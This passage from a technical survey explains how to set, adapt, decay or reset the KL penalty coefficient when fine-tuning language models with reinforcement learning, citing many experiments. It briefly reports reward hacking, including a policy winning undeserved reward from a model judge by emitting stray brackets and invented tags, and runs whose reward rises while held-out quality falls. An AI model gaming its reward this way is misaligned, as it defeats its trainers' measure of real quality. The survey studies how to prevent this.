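This collapse goes further than their theory predicts. With equal rewards, the optimal policy should keep the starting model's odds between 1 and 2 at any β above zero, so it should neither eliminate one of them nor reverse the preference. Something in the training must therefore have caused at least part of the collapse. Chance is a plausible cause. If a few batches happen to contain more 1s than 2s, the policy shifts towards 1, and a weak penalty pulls it back only slowly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues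 that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that the KL term only opposes that pressure, which is why β needs careful tuning.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to change the reward. Their method picks, from the responses above a quality threshold, the one that the reference considers most likely, and calls it the anchor $z$. Every other response $y$ above the threshold then gets the reward

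$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\rm ref}(z)-\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\big)$$

Substituting this into the closed form cancels $\pi_{\rm ref}(y)$, so all the good responses become equally likely at the optimum. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the rarer one needs a bonus of only $0.1\times\log 3=0.11$ to become as likely as the other at β = 0.1.

In the task with two integers, many runs with this reward learned to give both answers about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, the reverse-KL version produced 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per ten samples, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training. It also scored higher on a reward model not used in training, at 1.45 against 1.32.

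Long responses could be a problem for this method, because the bonus uses the log-probability of the whole response. Two correct solutions of different lengths can easily differ by 100 nats under the reference. At β = 0.05, the less likely solution would then get a bonus of 5, five times the reward for being correct. Making every correct response equally likely is a sensible goal for two integers, but a strange one for essays, because nobody would write most of the acceptable versions.

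### Choosing a value

The first step is to fix the units of the reward and the KL penalty. For a learned reward model, this means scoring a few thousand responses from the reference policy and dividing all scores by their standard deviation. A reward that is always 0 or 1 can stay as it is. The next step is to check whether the code sums or averages the token penalties. Whichever it uses for training, logging the sequence-level KL in nats keeps runs with different response lengths comparable.

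A rough first guess for β comes from deciding how much KL divergence a gain in reward justifies. If a gain of 1 justifies about 50 nats, β is 1/50, or 0.02. The values tested around that guess should be a factor of 3 to 10 apart and include zero. The right value may be two orders of magnitude away, so trying only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 is unlikely to be informative. For a verifiable reward, a first pass might use 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and a second pass could then try values spaced by a factor of 3 around the best one. Low values are worth testing because, according to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models with verifiable rewards have no KL term.

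How far the KL moves between two neighbouring values depends on the shape of the reward curve. Gao and colleagues observed that the proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. If the reward were exactly $c\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, maximising $c\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ would give

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{c^2}{4\beta^2}$$

Tripling β would then cut the final KL to a ninth, and raising β tenfold would cut it to a hundredth. If the reward is capped at 1, this pattern no longer holds once the policy is nearly always right, and a short run may end before the policy reaches that point.

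Checkpoints saved throughout each run can be used to make two plots. The first, reward against steps, shows how quickly a run learns and whether it is stable. It can't be used to choose β with a learned reward model, because the smallest coefficient will usually get the highest reward while the text gets worse. The second shows true quality against KL for every checkpoint. It needs a measure of quality that training did not use, such as human comparisons, a separate reward model, or unseen problems together with some tests from outside the training task. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses a similar design. It compares PPO with another algorithm over a range of coefficients by plotting reward against KL, and also has a language model judge the two algorithms' responses at each coefficient.

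If the curves for different coefficients lie on top of each other, the penalty is acting like early stopping. Using a small β and picking the checkpoint with the best held-out score then takes the least compute, and further tuning of β has little benefit. If the curve for a larger β lies above the others, the penalty is improving the policy and is worth the extra compute. If held-out quality is still rising at the end of every run, the runs were too short to need a limit, and β mainly affects how fast the policy learns. For creative or open-ended tasks, the number of distinct answers should also be measured, since a policy can lose diversity without losing any reward.

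These plots are best limited to one algorithm each, because different methods use very different amounts of KL. Picking the best of 1,000 samples moves the distribution by only $\log 1000-0.999$, or 5.9 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same improvement. The learning rate is also worth sweeping together with β if there is enough compute, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further before the run ends. The team behind the book summaries treated those two as the main settings to tune.

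The last step is to repeat the best one or two settings with other seeds. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, which made them hard to compare. A fixed coefficient sets the penalty per nat but not the final KL. In the formula above, with β = 0.05, a run with $c=0.5$ would settle at 25 nats, and one whose seed gave $c=0.6$ would settle at 36. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the KL in advance and adjusted β during training to reach it.

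## Steering the coefficient towards a KL budget

An adaptive controller raises β when the measured KL is above a chosen budget, in nats, and lowers it when the KL is below. To make runs with different seeds comparable, Ziegler and colleagues used the rule

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-B}{B},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

where $B$ is the budget and the clip replaces any error outside the range −0.2 to 0.2 with the nearer limit. They set the budget at 6 nats for training a model to write descriptive text, 10 for positive text, and 8 for the runs that used a sentiment classifier as the reward. The responses had 24 tokens, so these budgets allow 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33 nats per token.

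Suppose the KL is 12 nats and the budget is 6. The relative error is 1, the clip cuts it to 0.2, and β grows by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double. The clip applies whenever the KL is above 7.2 nats or below 4.8, so a KL of 70 nats raises β no faster than a KL of 7.2. This keeps one unusual batch from destabilizing the run, but it also makes the controller slow to correct the policy when it has drifted far.

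Training libraries usually write the rule a little differently. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, each update multiplies β by

$$1+e_t\,\frac{n}{H}$$

where $n$ is a count of steps and $H$ is a setting called the horizon. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* has the same horizon setting. If $n$ counts samples and the horizon is 10,000, the batches of 1,024 that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks give a gain of 0.102, almost exactly their 0.1. With batches of 256, the largest possible increase is 0.51% per update and doubling takes about 136 updates. Both cases need about 35,000 samples to double β.

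The code's description of $n$ as the number of training steps taken is easy to misread. If a developer passes 1 for each update and keeps the same horizon, the controller needs about 35,000 updates to double β, so the coefficient is effectively fixed.

### Why the KL overshoots

β stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the run settles at all, it settles with the KL at the budget. Taking logarithms shows why:

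$$\log\beta_t\approx\log\beta_0+0.1\sum_{s<t}e_s$$

The coefficient reflects the sum of all past errors, so even a small lasting gap keeps changing it. Closing the gap is possible only if some value of β produces the chosen KL. In the earlier example with two responses, a budget of 0.41 nats leads to β = 0.5. The KL there can't exceed 2.30 nats, so with a budget of 3 nats, β would keep falling for as long as the run lasted.

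Because the controller adds up past errors, it also takes time to reverse their effect on β. Every run starts at zero KL, so β initially falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to reach 80% of the budget, β drops to 13% of its starting value. The penalty is therefore far too weak when the policy passes the budget, and restoring β takes about another 100 updates at the maximum rate.

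A simple model gives a sense of how bad this can be. Suppose that under a constant β the KL would settle at a level proportional to $1/\beta^2$, as in the last section, and that it takes about $\tau$ updates to get there. Near the budget, let $x$ be the relative excess of the KL, $u$ the gap between $\log\beta$ and its correct value, and $K$ the controller's gain. Then

$$\dot x=-\frac{x+2u}{\tau},\qquad \dot u=Kx,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot x+\frac1\tau\,\dot x+\frac{2K}{\tau}\,x=0$$

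This is the equation of a damped spring, and it oscillates whenever $\tau$ is greater than $1/(8K)$. At a gain of 0.1, that threshold is 1.25 updates, and a language model almost certainly responds more slowly. With $\tau=50$, the KL swings above and below the budget about once every 100 updates, and each peak is about 37% as high as the one before. Preventing the swings would require a gain below 0.0025, and β would then take nearly 1,400 updates to double. The style runs of Ziegler and colleagues lasted only about 1,950 updates.

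### PPO's rule of 2017

Schulman and colleagues had already used an adaptive coefficient β in the PPO paper, for the KL penalty they tested as an alternative to clipping. After each policy update they measured $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm old}\|\pi)$. They doubled β if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target, halved it if the divergence was below the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise left it unchanged. They adapted β because a single value rarely works well across different problems, or even throughout one run.

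Under this rule, a KL of twice the target doubles β in a single update. PPO can change β this much because the KL from the previous policy restarts at zero with each batch, so the measured value mostly reflects the β used in that update. But the KL from a fixed reference builds up over the whole run. Doubling β on every update would make it about a thousand times larger after ten updates, before the policy had much time to respond.

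PPO's KL target limits the size of each step, not the total drift, so the 2017 results are weak evidence about KL budgets for language models. They are still one of the few direct comparisons of adaptive and fixed coefficients. On the robotics tasks, the best adaptive setting scored 0.74 and the best fixed one 0.72, so adapting β gained little there. Schulman and colleagues did find that β's starting value hardly mattered, because the rule corrected it quickly.

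### The budget as a constraint

A KL budget turns training into a constrained problem, which is to maximise $\mathbb E[R]$ while keeping the KL at or below $B$. The standard approach is to write the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\beta)=\mathbb E[R]-\beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})-B\big)$$

For any given β, the term $\beta B$ is a constant, so the best policy is the same $\pi^*$ as with a fixed penalty. The coefficient is now a Lagrange multiplier, and the algorithm must find the value at which the policy meets the constraint. The usual method, dual ascent, improves the policy while changing β in proportion to $\mathrm{KL}-B$ and keeping it nonnegative. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes PPO's adaptive rule as a step of this kind. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, gives the same interpretation of a rule that updates β multiplicatively and tracks a moving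 average of the KL.

Ziegler and colleagues' rule changes β by a percentage, which has a practical advantage over changing it in steps of a fixed size. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the required β ten times larger. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the usual additive update then behaves as though its gains were ten times too small. A percentage update needs only a starting value ten times larger. Unlike a fixed β of 0.05, a budget of 10 nats keeps its meaning when the reward scale changes.

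*CLAUSE* (2025) uses multipliers for budgets on latency, tokens and search, and interprets each multiplier as the gain from loosening its budget by one unit. With a KL budget, β is the multiplier and can be interpreted the same way. If the reward is $0.5\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, a run with a budget of 25 nats settles at β = 0.05, and a 26th nat would add about 0.05 to the reward. If β has fallen almost to zero by the end of a run, the budget is not restraining the policy, and a larger one would not increase the reward.

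### What PID control adds

Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual multiplier update is what engineers call integral control, since it acts on the sum of past errors, and that overshoot and oscillation are typical of it. They add two terms to make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. With $\Delta_t=\mathrm{KL}_t-B$ and negative values replaced by zero, their rule applied to a KL budget is

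$$\beta_t=\Big(K_P\,\Delta_t+K_I\sum_{s\le t}\Delta_s+K_D\,(\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{t-1})_+\Big)_+$$

The proportional term depends only on the current error, so it drops to zero as soon as the KL returns to the budget. The derivative term raises β while the KL is climbing, even if it is still under the budget, and does nothing while the KL falls.

In the spring model, a proportional term that multiplies β by $e^{px}$ increases the damping from $1/\tau$ to $(1+2p)/\tau$. With $\tau=50$ and a gain of 0.1, $p=2.7$ is enough to remove the swings. However, the term also makes β sensitive to noise. If one batch happens to give a KL estimate 10% above the budget, β jumps by 31% for that update. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the inputs to both new terms because their measurements were noisy.

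They tested the controller on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. With integral control alone, the number of hazards touched oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and kept rewards high. A much larger integral gain also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extreme values and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot.

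*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters using a method similar to GRPO. A PID controller adjusted β to keep the average token-level KL near 0.15 nats, within a corridor of 0.10 to 0.20. In a later phase, when the model kept learning at test time, the KL stayed below 0.2, but removing the safeguards pushed it above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This shows that the model needed some constraint, but not that a PID controller works better than a well-chosen constant β.

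*TROLL* (2025) avoids feedback altogether by calculating the multiplier for each token. It constrains the KL between the new and previous next-token distributions, and the solution is a weighted geometric average of the two:

$$\log\pi(v)=\frac{\log\tilde\pi(v)+\eta\,\log\pi_{\rm old}(v)}{\eta+1}+\text{constant}$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the distribution before the correction and $\eta$ is the multiplier. Both distributions are known, so the method can solve for $\eta$ without waiting for the policy to respond. But like clipping, it limits the size of each step, not the total distance from the starting model.

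### Choosing the budget

The pilot sweep described in the last section can be used to set the budget. If held-out quality peaks or levels off at about 20 nats, 20 nats is a reasonable budget. The coefficient from the pilot run that finished nearest that KL is a good starting value for β. Holding β there until the KL first reaches the budget avoids the early fall to 13% in the example above.

Limits on β prevent a similar problem later. A thousand updates far below the budget would shrink β to about two billionths of its starting value, and β would need another thousand to recover once the KL exceeded the budget. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), which reuses PPO's doubling and halving, keeps β between 0.01 and 5. *PowerGenie* (2026), which uses PPO to train a model that designs power converters, also sets a minimum and a maximum. It multiplies β by $\exp(\alpha(\mathrm{KL}-B))$, without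 dividing the error by the budget, so anyone who changes the budget should also rescale $\alpha$.

The KL estimate has to be unbiased, because the controller brings the estimate to the target even when the true KL is different. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, k2 was 44% too high on average. With a bias of that size, a controller aiming for 10 nats would hold the true KL at about 7. The sequence-level k1, averaged over the batch, is a better input, and the sum over the vocabulary is better still.

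A budget in nats per response becomes stricter as responses grow longer, as does a summed penalty with a fixed β. The controller adds to this effect by raising β as the total KL rises. A budget per token avoids this, but padding a response with text on which the policy and the reference model agree lowers the average KL. It is safer to keep the budget per response, log the average length alongside the KL, and repeat the quality-against-KL plot whenever the length has roughly doubled.

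### Can one budget suit every prompt?

Some prompts need more KL than others. A prompt the model already answers correctly needs none, but one it answers correctly one time in a billion needs 20.7 nats for the model to get it right every time. If that second prompt had its own limit of 10 nats, the model could give the right answer only about 52% of the time.

The controller limits only the average KL, and the same β applies to every prompt. Suppose the rewards on two prompts are $0.3\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $0.9\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the average budget is 10 nats. The controller settles at β = 0.106, where the first prompt uses 2 nats and the second uses 18. The average reward is 2.12, compared with 1.90 if each prompt used exactly 10 nats, because the same KL produces more reward on the second prompt. *LACONIC* (2026) limits average response length in the same way, so that hard problems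 can take more tokens than easy ones.

A KL budget needs tuning for each task, just as β does. Ziegler and colleagues chose different budgets for two tasks that differed only in the style of writing they rewarded. Gao and colleagues' results imply that a better reward model can also justify a larger budget. Changing the mix of prompts during a run also causes trouble, because a batch of harder problems raises the average KL and the controller then increases the penalty on every prompt.

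Some methods vary β between examples instead. *GuirlVG* (2025) trains models with GRPO to locate items on a computer screen, and multiplies β by each response's reward divided by the maximum reward. The KL penalty therefore applies only to responses that earn some reward, and the method has no target for the total KL. The paper reports a gain of 1.8% over the best fixed β tested. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) raises, lowers or keeps β for each pair of responses, then uses the batch's average β as the baseline for the next step. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), so it does not show that the same adjustment helps when the policy generates its own training data.

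### Where controllers fail

A controller can keep raising β until the penalty outweighs the reward. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* when they used PPO and the controller from Ziegler and colleagues to train a 125-million-parameter model to be helpful and harmless. The reward rose, then began to fall partway through the run. They attribute the fall to the policy drifting so far that the KL term dominated the reward. PPO without a KL penalty reached a higher reward, but at a much higher KL.

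The arithmetic makes their explanation plausible. They started β at 0.05. With the original gain, 200 updates well above the budget would multiply it by 52, to about 2.6. At 20 nats the penalty would then be 52 units of reward, and differences in reward would hardly affect the update. An upper limit on β prevents this. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by one plus the multiplier, so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates large.

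This ablation used one small model and one seed, and Zhu and colleagues were proposing a rival algorithm. They also saw instability in PPO without the controller, so the controller can't be the only cause. PPO became steadier with larger models, and at 6 billion parameters it controlled the KL slightly better than their own method did. The result is a good reason to log and limit β, but not to rule out controllers.

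A controller is more certain to fail with k1 in the loss, because that penalty adds noise without pulling the policy back. The controller would keep raising β while the KL stayed over budget, until the noise ruined the run. A β that climbs steadily while the KL fails to fall is a clear sign of this mistake, which might go unnoticed with a fixed β.

### A two-speed controller

*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) combines two adjustments to β. The fast one multiplies β by $1+4\tilde H$, where $\tilde H$ measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch. The slow one changes the underlying β by a small percentage, depending on how a moving average of the KL compares with a target of 0.04, and keeps it between 0.05 and 2. The paper trains with DPO, so it doesn't test a controller in online reinforcement learning.

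Two language-model judges preferred the result to that of a fixed β in 86% of comparisons. Without the moving average, the figure fell to 78%. But the training used only about 300 preference pairs, 120 steps and one seed. The fixed β was 0.2, both the best and the largest of the three values tried (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), so a larger constant might have done better. The fast adjustment can only raise β, so part of the gain could come from a larger average β rather than from adapting it.

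The explanation is also inconsistent. Chai writes that a high β amplifies updates and causes excessive drift from the reference, yet the slow adjustment raises β when drift is too high. If a high β did cause excessive drift, that adjustment would make it worse.

### What became of the practice

Other researchers adopted the original controller at first. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used it with a gain of 0.2, twice the original. TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, also included it up to version 0.11.4. Lambert notes that TRL's developers deleted it when they rewrote the library. The notes for the next release, *Major and breaking changes*, list the removal of the old PPO trainer, which was replaced by a newer one called PPOv2. PyTorch and OpenDILab still provide the controller, but recipes that keep the penalty now usually use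 a fixed coefficient.

A likely reason is that the controller replaces one setting with three (the budget, the horizon and the starting β) without good evidence that it produces a better model. None of these studies compares Ziegler and colleagues' controller with a well-tuned constant β in online training of a language model. A developer who wants the penalty to loosen over a run can also plan the decay in advance, without relying on feedback that could go wrong.

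The best reason to steer the coefficient is still the original one, to compare runs at the same KL. Comparisons of estimators like those of Shah and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues would be fairer if every stable run were steered to the same KL, measured with an unbiased estimate from the same code, rather than given the same coefficient. For a single production run, using a small constant β and choosing among saved checkpoints achieves much the same result with less tuning.

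## Loosening the penalty during training: decay schedules and reference resets

With a fixed reference and a fixed β, every run has a point beyond which moving further from the reference raises the penalty more than the reward. In the earlier example with a reward of $0.5\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and β = 0.05, that point is 25 nats. Going on to 36 nats would raise the reward by 0.5, from 2.5 to 3.0, but the penalty by 0.55, from 1.25 to 1.8. A short run may never reach that point, but a run of thousands of steps may reach it early and achieve little in the remaining steps.

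A developer who wants the policy to keep learning can lower β during training, or keep β fixed and replace the reference with a more recent copy of the policy. Neither method needs the target KL that a feedback controller requires.

### Lowering β on a schedule

*RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn questions into SQL database queries. The model can run draft queries and look up stored values before it answers, and the largest part of the reward is for a final query that returns the right rows. Training used GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the frozen starting model. The penalty coefficient β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 until step 80 and zero after that.

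They compared this schedule with β = 0 throughout on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, and accuracy was still improving after step 100. Final accuracy was 2.09 points higher with the schedule when the model gave its single most likely answer, and 1.96 points higher with a majority vote over 16 samples.

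Low entropy is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group. If the policy writes nearly the same query 16 times, all 16 rewards are usually equal, which makes every advantage zero. A penalty that slows the fall in entropy keeps the rewards within each group varied for longer.

However, Kakkar and colleagues did not test a constant β above zero. The gap in entropy opened during the first 40 steps, when β was constant at 0.005, so the result supports having a penalty early in training more than it supports the decay. They also used the schedule on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, where entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08. They say the schedule gave the best training curve there too, but give no score for a 31B run without a penalty.

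Decaying the KL coefficient to zero is reasonable when the reward comes from checking answers against a database. With a learned reward model, it would remove the penalty just when the policy's outputs are furthest from the text on which the reward model is reliable.

### What a reference reset does

A reference reset copies the current policy into the reference, so the measured KL drops to zero and the penalty starts again from there. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the effect of repeating this. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, and suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum $\pi_k$ before the next reset. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by $\exp(R/\beta)$, so

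$$\pi_k\propto\pi_{k-1}\exp\left(\frac{R}{\beta}\right)\propto\pi_0\exp\left(\frac{kR}{\beta}\right)=\pi_0\exp\left(\frac{R}{\beta/k}\right)$$

If each round reaches its optimum and the reference is then reset to that policy, k rounds with coefficient β end at the same policy as a single round with coefficient β/k. For example, four rounds at β = 0.1 end at the same policy as one round at 0.025.

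The earlier example with two responses (reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, rewards 0 and 1) shows the process at β = 1:

| Round | Equivalent single β | Probability of the better response | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |

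The equivalence goes further than the end point. Substituting the formula for $\pi_{k-1}$ into the objective of round $k$ gives

$$\mathbb E[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{k-1})=k\left(\mathbb E[R]-\frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\right)+\text{constant}$$

If every earlier round reached its optimum, training after a reset has the same objective, up to a constant factor, as training with the original reference and a smaller β. Any advantage of resets over lowering β must therefore come from rounds that stop short of the optimum or from the path the optimiser takes.

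Stopping a round before it reaches its optimum matters less at a larger β, because the policy's divergence from the optimum equals its shortfall in the objective divided by β. A shortfall of 0.01 leaves the policy 0.1 nats from the optimum at β = 0.1, but 0.4 nats away at β = 0.025. The larger β also more tightly constrains the proportions in which the policy gives equally good answers, though small errors can still add up over many rounds.

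*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) makes a related argument about coverage, which is how well a policy keeps giving probability to the good responses that the base model could produce. The policy can improve much only if the penalty towards the base model is weak, but a weak penalty does not prevent the loss of coverage. The paper shows that periodic resets let the policy approach the best achievable reward while preserving coverage, if training solves each round accurately enough.

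The β/k rule depends on the reverse KL. It is only approximate for most GRPO code, which usually puts k3 in the loss and so in effect penalizes the forward KL. In the same example, two forward-KL rounds at β = 1 give the better response a probability of 0.56, while one round at β = 0.5 gives 0.59. Four rounds at β = 1 give 0.87, while one round at β = 0.25 gives 0.78. Resets therefore loosen the forward-KL penalty slightly less than the rule predicts after two rounds, and more than it predicts after four.

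### When DeepSeek and NVIDIA reset the reference

DeepSeek reset the reference policy on a fixed schedule. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, for 10,400 steps with β = 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek did this because a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and the company wanted to balance exploration against stability. It used the same coefficient and interval in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1.

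That timetable divides the R1-Zero run into 26 rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the final policy would match the optimum of training with a single β of about 0.00004 against the original reference. Rounds of 400 steps probably ended well before their optimum, which would make the effective coefficient larger. DeepSeek reports no run with a fixed reference for comparison.

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) resets its reference when progress stops, by copying a recent policy into it. It also clears the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that set its step sizes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) attributes the resets to a stall after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective.

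Many of the same researchers describe such resets in more detail in a separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO with k3 in the loss and β = 0.0001. They reset the reference and the optimiser when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Their first run became unstable, and its score on programming contest problems dropped sharply when they extended it. They then made the first reset and continued with the same settings, and validation scores improved again. After a later plateau, they made two more resets and doubled the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32. In some cases a sudden jump in the measured KL accompanied the plateau.

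It is a little surprising that the KL term could dominate with so small a coefficient. If the code applies k3 to each token, as GRPO code usually does, a token that the policy has made more likely gets a penalty weight of at most 0.0001, while the advantages are typically around 1. The penalty can match that only on tokens that the policy has almost ruled out. A token that the reference considers 10,000 times as likely as the policy does gets a weight of about −1, and its k3 is 9,990, so a few such tokens could also explain the sudden jumps in measured KL. A reset returns every ratio to one and removes them at once. (Reward gradients partly cancel over a batch, so the penalty could also matter more on average than these weights suggest.)

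The recovery could also have come from clearing the optimiser state. *Scaling Up RL* does not test this separately from resetting the reference model, and most of the later stages also changed the data, the reward or the sampling.

### Resets against a smaller coefficient

If resets helped only by weakening the penalty, lowering β should work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task. Their design resembled that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model labelling about 278,000 pairs of summaries and a proxy supplying the training reward. They trained two sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, and two of Qwen 2.5. They reset the reference every 200 gradient steps.

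The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the one written by a person:

| Policy | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which is equivalent to five rounds at β = 0.3 under the β/k rule. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had roughly the same proxy reward, as the rule predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Five rounds of 200 steps end at step 1,000, so this comparison is one round late. They then plotted gold reward against KL from the starting model for a range of fixed coefficients, and none matched the run with resets.

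A decay schedule used β/i in round $i$ and kept the original reference, which has the same optimum as resetting the reference in every round. It performed better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how training behaves within a round. Just after a reset, the gradient is large and the reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters barely change the reward. They measured flatness by making 32 random changes to the parameters and recording the largest drop in reward. The proxy predicted the gold model's preferences better in these flatter regions. They think a narrow peak in the proxy reward is often an error that the policy has learned to exploit. The next round then starts where the proxy is more accurate, and the penalty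 holds the policy near that point, which a smaller β with the old reference does not do.

The measurements fit this account but do not prove it. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model samples discrete tokens. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards.

Their account also implies that resetting as soon as the reward levels off would miss most of the benefit, because the gradient shrank mainly after that point. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer rounds generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, but they chose 200 steps per round because 400 took too much computing time.

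### Regularising the gradient instead

If flat regions are what helps, training can look for them directly. Gradient regularisation maximises

$$\mathbb E[R]-\gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength. The code calculates the gradient $g$ of the loss, moves the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon g$, and calculates a second gradient $g'$ there using the same sampled responses. It then restores the original parameters and updates them with

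$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}$$

The extra term is large where the gradient changes quickly, which is where the reward surface is sharp. The method needs no reference model. In one setup, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

Ackermann and colleagues compared it with the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using GPT-4.1 nano to judge win rates. They also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where either a program or a small language model graded the training answers. All scores are percentages, and the GSM8K scores measure true accuracy.

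| Task and Qwen 2.5 model | No regularisation | KL penalty | KL with resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, program, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | not tested | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, program, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | not tested | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | not tested | 41.0 |
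| GSM8K, model judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | not tested | 67.8 |

The KL penalty helped when a model supplied the reward, but it was useless or harmful when a program did. With a model judge and without the penalty, the 1.5B policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In the 0.5B runs, the policy got undeserved reward from the judge by producing stray brackets and invented tags.

Gradient regularisation came first in every row, but the mathematics comparison is not quite even. Ackermann and colleagues tuned neither β, which they set to 0.05 in the KL runs, nor γ, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without a penalty. Gradient regularisation could also settle on a reward that is flat and wrong. They acknowledge this risk but did not see it in their experiments.

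Resets brought large gains on summarisation, but on AlpacaFarm they were slightly ahead of the ordinary KL penalty on one model and behind on two. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and stopped early when the win rate peaked, which left less time for repeated resets. In three repeats of the whole 1.5B pipeline, resets beat the other methods only with the most accurate reward model, where they won 42.4% of comparisons, compared with 40.2% for gradient regularisation and 38.5% for the KL penalty.

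### What the KL measures after a reset

After a reset, the logged KL is the distance from the latest reference, and it no longer limits drift from the original model. In the four-round example it never rose above 0.12 nats, while the policy ended 1.58 nats from where it started. Adding up the rounds doesn't recover the distance either, since the four values come to only 0.38 nats. When each round reaches its optimum, the gap after two rounds is

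$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_0)=\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi_2}[R]-\mathbb E_{\pi_1}[R]}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, a second round that raises the average reward by 0.3 therefore adds 3 nats that neither round's log contains.

Frequent resets can hide a failure that would otherwise be easy to spot. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The KL from the frozen reference keeps climbing in these runs, but frequent resets would remove that warning sign from the log. If the reference is there to preserve the base model's abilities, the paper recommends leaving it fixed and raising β or stopping earlier. It describes resets every 100 steps or so as safe only for algorithms designed around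 a moving reference.

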